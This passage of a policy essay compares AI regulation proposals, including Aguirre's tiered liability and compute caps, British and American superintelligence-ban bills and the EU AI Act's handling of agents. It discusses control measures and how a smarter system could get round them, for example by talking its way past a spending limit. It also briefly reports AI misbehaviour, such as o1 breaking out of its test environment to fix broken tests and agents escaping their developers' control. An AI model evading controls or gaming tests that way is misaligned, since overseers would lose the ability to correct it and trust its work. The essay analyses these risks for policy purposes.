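Credible estimates would be enough for the compute condition. For the others, the developer would have to prepare a safety case (a documented argument that the system meets the condition) and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it.

The fourth measure is a set of safety requirements that become stricter as a system gains more of the three properties.

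| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in no property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, with proof of controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
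| 4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's main concern is the combination of three properties, but only the top tier is a flat ban, and it is based on the amount of computation. A developer in tier 3 could still build AGI if it could guarantee that the risk was limited. Aguirre expects liability and safety requirements together to discourage companies from trying until they can make AGI controllable. Tier 3 would therefore work much like a ban until someone knew how to meet its conditions.

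### A cap at 10^27 and a trigger at 10^25

The AI Act and Aguirre's program both set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk and gives its developer additional duties, while the program only requires reporting. But the program also sets a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A developer that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP could do so under the Act if it met its duties, but would have to cancel the run under the program.

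Aguirre relies on computation for much the same reason as the EU. It is a poor proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, but regulators can count it and check the result. He wants any outright ban to be as clear as possible, and he knows of no equally clear test for autonomy or generality. He admits that a compute cap is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless the cap is quite low. The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, while liability and the tiers deal with AGI.

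The compute condition in the liability rules creates a gap like the one in the Act. The office model that can work alone for a week took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its running speed were also low enough, its developer could avoid strict liability no matter how autonomous and capable the model was. The tiers would still apply because they depend on the three properties. The developer would have to register the model before training and get approval before releasing it.

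Aguirre criticizes the Act for exempting military AI and for its weak hold over American companies. He also objects that it does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent their development, "only their EU deployment". This overstates what the Act prohibits, since it doesn't ban a system from EU deployment for being AGI or superintelligence either.

### Where other proposals draw the line

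The nonprofit ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the plan's first phase, countries would adopt laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions to keep these controls in place despite rivalry between states. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralized than his own, because all frontier development would pass through one international body and categorical bans would replace his graded restrictions. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

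In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose "Scientist AI," a non-agentic system that would help researchers understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents that others build despite the risks. The proposal is a research plan, though its authors hope policymakers will favor it. Scientist AI could be very capable and general because its safety would come from its lack of agency. Under Aguirre's program it would fall in tier 2, so it would still need an approved safety case.

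In a 2025 paper, researchers at Hugging Face focused on autonomy alone, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their line is stricter than Aguirre's for an unskilled agent with no limits on what it does, which he might place in tier 1. It is looser for an expert system that can do almost anything but must ask permission at important steps.

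These proposals therefore disagree about some systems that are neither simple tools nor AGI. A legislator who wanted a tool-only law would have to choose between the proposals before drafting definitions.

### Measuring autonomy and generality

Aguirre's definitions depend on words such as "significant", "wide" and "complex", and he acknowledges that firm lines around AGI are hard to draw. He also rejects the idea of a single human level of intelligence, because people differ greatly and an AI system can be far better than them at one task and far worse at another. Yet his test for strong intelligence is whether a system performs like a human expert. If a model writes software as well as a senior engineer but can't plan a week of family meals, whether it matches experts "across a broad range of tasks" depends on which tasks the examiner chooses.

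Autonomy raises a similar problem. A regulator could measure the longest job a system can finish alone, but the result might be two days for programming and ten minutes for booking a hotel. It would also depend on the tools the tester provided.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence is unsuitable as a concept for policy because it is poorly defined and can't be measured on one scale. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit a system's power by restricting its access to money, machines and data, even if it is very capable.

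The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that size is hard to define too. A very long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person, depending on the measure, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger. Similarly, an AI system could be so far ahead of people that arguments about the exact scale would no longer matter.

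This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. It is less helpful to a regulator, who will mostly have to judge systems near the line.

Aguirre's program puts the burden of proof for borderline systems on developers. A company that wants lighter liability because its system is narrow has to persuade an agency or auditor that it is narrow, and the company bears the risk if the definition is unclear. This would make evasion harder, but it could discourage harmless products whose makers can't afford a long dispute with an agency. The agency would still need some standard for deciding which safety cases to accept, and Aguirre leaves much of that to company consortia working with nonprofits and governments.

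Another option is to forbid specific abilities that testers can check for. Aguirre suggests banning some work outright, including work on systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or are designed to escape confinement. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another server is easier than deciding whether it is "highly autonomous". Bills to ban superintelligence, which the next section examines, use lists of this kind.

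### Turning a tool into an agent

A tool can sometimes become an agent with very little extra software. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay the independent writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, quotes Holden Karnofsky's influential description of the difference. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would best achieve an aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky took this as good news because programmers could stop after the first step. But anyone with a program that recommends actions can write a second program to carry them out.

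Language models are easy to turn into agents. A developer can put a model in a loop that prompts it for the next step, runs that step with a browser or another tool, returns the result to the model and repeats. Aguirre acknowledges that such wrappers can do this. In early 2025, he estimated a 90% chance that adding known techniques to existing models would bring AI to human-level agency.

Aguirre's definitions partly address this problem. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone can "easily" make it so, and it loses the lighter treatment for passive systems if modest changes would let it work alone. A provider therefore couldn't sell a capable chatbot as a tool and leave customers to add the loop that lets it act autonomously. Aguirre also assumes that users will remove any safeguards they can from downloadable models, so he would not exempt those models.

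The drawback of this approach is that fewer systems count as tools. If someone can write a wrapper in an afternoon, nearly every capable language model is strongly autonomous in this sense, and the best ones are strong in all three properties. Only weak models, narrow models and systems whose controls users can't remove clearly still count as tools.

Aguirre hopes that the last group will be large. He would allow systems that combine several AI models and ordinary programs. Such a system could be highly general and capable as a whole, provided that no part was close to AGI and people stayed in control. A laboratory, for example, might use one model to propose experiments and another to predict their results, while a scientist decides which to run. People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would need guaranteed limits on what it could do.

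Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a good reason to believe it, as with safety figures for aircraft. The strongest guarantees would be mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025, developers could prove only simple properties of fairly short programs, though Aguirre expects AI to make longer proofs possible. The boundary between a controlled composite system and a disguised agent therefore depends on methods that were still immature when he proposed it.

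Some people who share his fears think the problem begins earlier, in training. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. If this is right, a company could train an agent while trying to build a tool. Gwern has a related worry that a sufficiently clever tool has to search through many possible plans to give good advice, and that this search could itself produce dangerous strategies.

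Bengio proposes designing an AI system, called Scientist AI, without agency from the start, instead of training a general model and then trying to restrain it. But people could still turn it into an agent by attaching it to software that acts on its answers, unless developers prevented it. A rule about models alone would not be enough, because the dangerous agent would be the combined system.

### Economic pressure towards agents

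Gwern gives two reasons why agents will outcompete tools. The first is speed. If a person's work takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, then even infinitely fast software can't speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Suppose preparing 100 orders takes an hour and checking them takes a manager another hour. If software prepares the orders in one minute, the job still takes 61 minutes. A competitor whose software also sends the orders unchecked finishes in one minute.

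People who rarely overrule a machine may also lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each player had a computer to help. At first the combination was stronger than the computer alone, but by about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

The second reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments, look things up and use more computation on hard questions. Gwern also offers a simple proof that agents can't perform worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to only give answers, as a tool does, and can act when that helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. It also covers only performance, so an agent may still do something disastrous even though it could have stayed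 passive.

Language models complicate this second argument, because they learned a great deal just by predicting text. Gwern takes them as evidence of a different danger, because GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well.

Aguirre agrees about the commercial pressure. He thinks companies want AGI because it could replace workers, whose pay is a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. His liability rules are meant to weaken that incentive. A company might save a billion euros by replacing its staff with agents, but the agents' developer would risk unlimited claims for any harm they caused, so it might charge more or decline to sell them. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to continue. The economic argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on voluntary restraint,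 but a weaker reason to doubt that a law with effective penalties would work.

Such a law would have to cover most places where companies could build agents. If only Europe adopted it, developers could move their work elsewhere and European firms would compete against faster rivals. Aguirre therefore wants an agreement between at least the United States and China.

He also argues that people would give up little if they chose tools. Biologists with excellent models of proteins and cells could still find new drugs without an AI system that runs the whole laboratory. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, which he calls a real loss. But people could still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, while a catastrophe might be permanent. This argument is less comforting to someone who is already ill, and its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

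### Control without drastic restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor share Gwern's doubts about requiring human approval of every action. They expect the person either to approve actions without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor. But they see many other ways to control AI, most of them familiar from other kinds of engineering. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, give it only the access it needs and make its actions reversible. It can also install automatic circuit breakers. For example, an AI purchasing agent might send routine orders by itself but lose access to the bank account after spending €10,000 in a day.

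They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that ordinary regulation can deal with companies that still neglect safety. They are optimistic because they predict that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

The AI Futures Project rejects that prediction because it sees no reason for the limits of intelligence to be close to human ability. It accepts that monitoring and access limits are useful while AI is near the human level, partly because they buy time to find something better. It thinks they would work about as well against a much smarter system as ordinary computer security works against a national spy agency. A spending limit, for example, fails if the agent can persuade someone to raise it or can get money elsewhere.

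Kapoor and Narayanan extended their case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers may justify unusual restrictions on companies. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, while the techniques for building AI are widely known and competitors match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict downloadable models and perhaps approve each new release, and the restrictions would grow as AI improved. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

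Aguirre's program addresses part of that challenge by setting numerical caps and specifying which systems need approval. It also relies on a scarce physical ingredient, advanced chips, which are very hard to manufacture. He thinks they would be easier to control than uranium because security features can be built into them.

But the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, an ability that first required 10^27 FLOP would require only about 10^25 after five years. The agency would have to lower its cap a hundredfold, to the Act's current threshold, to keep restricting the same ability. Cheaper chips would add to the problem, because the limits would reach ever smaller groups of machines.

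Aguirre concedes that compute caps may eventually become irrelevant and that regulators might then need rules based directly on risk or capability. He still thinks the caps would provide valuable time. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend time and money on resilience, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They warn that if a country relies mainly on restrictions, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could leave it exposed. That risk is a good reason to invest in defenses under either approach, though better hospital software would do little to control a system that was already outwitting its operators.

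## How draft laws turn capability limits into offences

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. The bills are narrower than Aguirre's program, because they target only superintelligence and the abilities that might lead to it. But they contain definitions, defences and prison terms, so they show in more detail what a capability restriction would require of a company.

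The British draft law is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. ControlAI, the nonprofit behind *A Narrow Path*, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the September bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed.

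### A definition based on effects

The British draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft's definition of an AI system is about as broad as the AI Act's and covers any system that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify.

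Under this approach, a court would not have to decide whether a system is general or how many tasks it does better than people. The definition would exclude a model that outperformed every living chemist if it could not hinder the police, and it might include a narrow program that could shut down the army's communications. An extremely powerful hacking tool under human direction could also count, because the definition does not require the system to act alone.

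A prosecutor would only have to prove that the system could do the damage, but even that would be difficult. Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, and if a system did defeat it, the police might no longer be able to arrest the system's makers. Most of the draft's practical effect would therefore come from its rules on precursors, the things a developer would probably need to build superintelligence.

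### Precursor skills and the test of independence

The draft requires the Home Secretary to list four abilities as precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems without authorization
- persuading or deceiving people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm
- obtaining enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

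The Home Secretary could add other skills with Parliament's approval. The second skill excludes conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, so a system would not count as having it just because it is good at persuading people of a political opinion.

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction of the important steps. Merely approving the system's choices, or supplying money and access when it requests them, does not count as meaningful direction. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to break into a bank's network. The agent is acting independently if it finds the weakness, writes the attack and carries it out while the thief types in a few codes. It probably isn't acting independently if the thief works out the attack and uses the agent to write pieces of code.

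The test depends on what the system can do, however its maker sells it. A security company might require an employee to approve every command its agent runs, but the agent would still have the skill if it could do the same job without those approvals. Aguirre treats passive systems in much the same way, and here the draft comes closest to a tool-only rule. A program that can only help a person directing the attack lacks the skill, even if it makes that person far more dangerous.

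The draft would have the Home Secretary register major suppliers of AI computing power, starting with those that provide a large share of the national supply. It sets no cap on computing power and no threshold in FLOP. Registered suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Any supplier, registered or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its computing power to commit an offence under the law.

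### The offences in the British draft

The main offence is intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Facilitating includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Possessing a system with such a skill would not in itself be a crime.

On a literal reading of the draft, a company would commit an offence by training a model to break into networks unaided, even if the aim was to help hospitals find their weaknesses before criminals do. If charged with the intentional version of the crime, the company could not use as a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was part of research for some other purpose. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the company could develop and sell the model if it complied with the applicable duties.

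The reckless version of the offence matters more for general-purpose models, because their skills tend to improve together. If a company makes a model better at programming, the model will probably become better at hacking too. Once a precursor skill has materially improved, the draft presumes there was a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The court would then ask whether the company ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

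The Home Secretary would have to issue regulations on the precautions that developers must take. These precautions include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, not rewarding precursor skills during training, and managing other abilities that are likely to improve those skills. A company that neglected a relevant precaution would normally count as reckless. Regulations that do not yet exist would therefore largely determine whether a company could lawfully keep improving a programming model.

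The rule on automated AI research is stricter. It forbids work that aims to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A researcher in London could choose five of fifty experiments proposed by an AI system and have the system run them. If the system chose the five itself and used the results to plan and run another round overnight, the laboratory would probably be breaking the law. The ban also covers the autonomous design of AI chips and the creation of training data.

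| Offence in the May 2026 draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment for individuals; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence | The same |
| Intentionally pursuing automated AI research | The same |
| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or ignoring an order to stop | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
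| Failing to take the required precautions | A fine, with limits that the Home Secretary would set |

The 10% figure is the higher one for companies with turnover above £180 million. A company with turnover of £20 billion would risk a £2 billion fine, plus about £2.7 million for each day it continued. The AI Act's heaviest fine is 7% of turnover. After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would also have to confiscate the relevant model parameters, data, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction. A recall under the AI Act would leave the developer with its model.

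Individuals could be guilty alongside their company if they were even partly responsible. To defend themselves, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in the forbidden work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who knew about the work but objected to it could not use this defence. The draft also provides for separate schemes to protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report accidents.

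Inspectors could test a company's system without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. If a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The offences also apply to the government, with no military exemption like the one in the AI Act. They do not cover work carried out wholly abroad, so an American laboratory could still train a superintelligence in Texas without breaking British law.

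The May draft contains some mistakes that would matter in court. For example, the clause on fines for neglecting precautions refers to a subsection about ministerial reviews instead of the one that creates the offence.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the Act's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

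The second definition resembles the British one, with humanity in place of the British authorities. The first would require a comparison with people, and its wording seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That version would have outlawed a system that was only as good as people at most things, so it came close to banning AGI. Press accounts of the introduced bill mention only systems that exceed human ability.

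The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill, which defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also names the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

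Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits, including for internal use. The American ban goes much further than the British draft, which mostly punishes people for improving precursor skills and does not restrict existing systems unless they are superintelligent or the Home Secretary intervenes. The American ban could also cover a model that only helped a human expert design a weapon, whereas the British draft requires that a system be able to hack, manipulate or design weapons independently.

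A separate rule would pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Under this rule, the company with two language models could continue work on the one with 70 billion parameters but would have to stop developing the one with 400 billion.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The department, advised by an expert board, would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

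Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, the sponsors compared these terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and said companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

### Whether the bills would outlaw AI already in use

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American bill would criminalize leading AI systems that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI use in research.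 Lawyers could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it.

Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, because most AI systems take far fewer than 10^25 operations to train. But his response does not address Reason's point about the precursor ban, which has no such threshold. The owner of a small program that deceives people by bluffing at poker would have to argue that bluffing could never lead to superintelligence.

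The sponsors could also accept that the bill covers current models and argue that it should. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. It also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. In this view, the bill holds companies to their own promises. But those promises applied only if safeguards were inadequate, while the ban on precursors would apply even to a system with excellent safeguards.

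The British draft is less exposed to this objection because it does not ban owning or selling a system with a precursor skill. It could still disrupt ordinary products. An AI agent that runs an online shop well enough to rent its own servers arguably has the financial skill already. If its maker trains it to run the shop better, that could count as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft's general definition of a precursor skill includes being a sign that superintelligence is near, and the maker could reply that skill at running a shop is no such sign. Sensible regulations could exclude such cases, but without them the maker would depend on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges.

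### Vague definitions and criminal penalties

Vague wording is more serious in a criminal law than in a policy essay because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. The American bill does not make clear how to count the domains in which a system outperforms people. Reason also notes that "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, appears once in the bill without a definition. The British draft's list of dangerous technology includes vehicles that can cause physical harm, a category that covers every car.

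These terms matter more because both laws would punish recklessness. A developer who did not intend to build superintelligence could still commit a crime by taking a risk that a court later considered unreasonable.

Defenders can reply that criminal law often relies on such standards. A driver can go to prison for dangerous driving even though no statute lists every dangerous maneuver. They can add that an exact list of forbidden AI abilities would encourage developers to work around it. This reply is fair where people broadly agree on what is reasonable, as they do about driving. But AI developers disagree deeply about which research is reckless, so a jury would have much less guidance.

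The British draft deals with part of the problem by leaving thresholds and test methods to regulations. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers each precaution addressed and why the precautions went no further than necessary, and review the explanation at least every six months. Developers would get clearer rules, but Parliament would be approving life sentences before anyone knew exactly how much improvement in a skill the law allowed.

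### Lost benefits and the case for acting alone

Both bills could delay useful technology. The American pause would apply regardless of a system's purpose, so it would stop work on a large model meant only for medical research. Under the British draft, a model that could independently design a dangerous virus would have a precursor skill even if its maker wanted it for vaccines.

Supporters argue that most of AI's benefits do not depend on superintelligence. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which supports a ban, says the law should redirect companies away from uncontrollable systems while the country continues to use AI for growth. The British draft would leave most specialized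 tools unrestricted, because few have a precursor skill. But neither bill appears to exempt tools in general, and a specialized system for hacking or weapons design would not be exempt just because it is narrow.

Some people who want strict regulation oppose the American bill. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

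One concern about a ban in a single country is that developers elsewhere would continue. President Trump has described AI as a race in which whoever wins superintelligence wins. Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban, but neither makes its domestic prohibition conditional on an agreement. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with China. A domestic ban would not protect either country from a superintelligence built abroad, but it would remove one place to build one. That matters more in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

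### Political support and current status

The British government does not support Sobel's bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In a November 2025 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government said that the possibility of superintelligence was uncertain but serious, and that existing rules already regulated AI. Those rules mostly concern what people do with AI, so they would not stop a company from building a superintelligence in private.

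More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also want him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. The second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November. The bill would then have to pass its remaining stages in both houses, which private members' bills rarely do without government support. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

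The American bill also has little chance of passing in its present form. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, so the narrower version would still need a usable definition of AI that improves AI.

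## Applying both kinds of rule to the same systems

The British and American bills target AI that can act without human direction. The EU's lawmakers agreed on the AI Act before such agents were widely used, and they wrote no separate rules for them.

### How the Act treats AI agents

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover agents, although it calls its views on them "only preliminary". It regards the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities as especially relevant to agents. For instance, a company that sells a shopping agent may have to make sure the agent doesn't learn to pressure confused elderly customers.

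*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice, because a law that named particular designs would need rewriting whenever developers changed them. An agent plans, uses outside tools, carries out steps without asking and adjusts to the results, all of which fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy". But the model inside an agent often comes from another company, and regulators then have to supervise the system and the model under different sets of rules.

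The Act's heaviest requirements for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its job, not on its autonomy alone. Nannini and colleagues sort agents by what they do and find that one that screens CVs is high-risk. A coding agent that writes software, tests it and installs it on servers is mainly subject to transparency requirements, even though a mistake could take a whole company offline. The same is true of a customer service agent that issues refunds, until it starts to influence decisions about credit or insurance.

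General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they can do all these jobs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits the system's purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales brochure showed the agent ranking job applicants. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the draft also assesses agentic systems as a whole. This should stop a provider from splitting a recruiting agent into several parts that each look harmless.

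Most agents therefore stay out of the high-risk tier either because their job is not on the list or because their provider has carefully excluded the listed jobs. Such exclusions depend on paperwork that customers may ignore.

### Who is responsible for an agent

Suppose an American laboratory supplies a model, a software firm in Lyon builds it into an agent that processes invoices, and a furniture maker uses the agent. The laboratory must document the model and, if it is a systemic-risk model, manage its large-scale dangers. The software firm, as the system's provider, must respect the bans and meet any transparency or high-risk duties that apply. The furniture maker, as deployer, has the fewest duties.

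If the furniture maker starts using the agent to decide whom to promote, which is a high-risk use, it changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the software firm must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the firm escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the agent for high-risk uses. The software firm thus benefits twice from the same exclusion, while the furniture maker has heavy duties and little help meeting them.

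This division of labor also means that each company may have only part of the information needed to explain a failure, such as the agent paying forged invoices. The laboratory knows the model but can't foresee every tool that customers will attach to it. The furniture maker can see what the agent does but can't examine the model.

### Why agents fit the Act poorly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a provider can define a system's boundaries before release, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also promised to deliver products in person, and it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to almost anyone who asked.

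A later version, with a second agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Testing the system at Anthropic would have been a poor way to predict how it would behave at the *Journal*, although the model and the job had changed little.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to define for a program that sorts X-rays, because each image has a right answer. It is harder to define for an agent that runs a shop, because there is no set of right answers to check its decisions against. The agent might also reach its sales target by a method its owner would never have allowed.

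Adaptation causes another difficulty because a high-risk system may need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which doesn't include changes the provider planned for. An agent that remembers past jobs and revises its methods could modify itself substantially without anyone noticing. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Once those requirements apply, they would come close to limiting a property of the system, but only in high-risk uses, so the same agent could still drift when used to write advertisements.

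Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful than Gardhouse and colleagues about the rest. They advise providers to list everything an agent can do to the outside world, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is practical for the invoice agent, which might have five connections, but much less so for a general agent with a web browser, which can reach almost any service on the internet.

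### A frontier agent on public sale

Suppose a developer trains its models in California and employs researchers in Dublin and London. It sells an AI agent to anyone with a credit card. The underlying model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The agent can work unsupervised for several days on software, research or office tasks, about as well as a human expert. It can also find and exploit security flaws without help.

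The model is 30 times over the AI Act's compute threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models. The agent must tell people they are dealing with AI. The developer excludes recruitment, lending and the other high-risk uses in all its materials. The AI Office supervises both the model and the agent because the same company made them.

None of this prevents the sale. The developer must assess the risk from the agent's hacking ability, and could respond by blocking suspicious requests and vetting security firms that want full access. The Commission could intervene if it found these safeguards too weak.

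Aguirre's program would place the agent in tier 3 because it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer would have needed approval before training. Before release, it would also have to guarantee limited risk and prove that people can control the agent. Developers don't yet know how to prove this about a large language model, so the agent would not be on sale. A large enough service could reach tier 4, where no proof would get it approved. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach the cap on running speed.

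Under the British draft, the developer could sell the agent in Britain unless it was capable enough to count as superintelligence. But researchers in London who materially improved the agent's ability to break into computers unaided could face life imprisonment, because that ability is a precursor skill. Their colleagues could do the same work in Dublin without breaking British law, and the company could then sell the improved agent in London.

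### A stronger model used only inside the company

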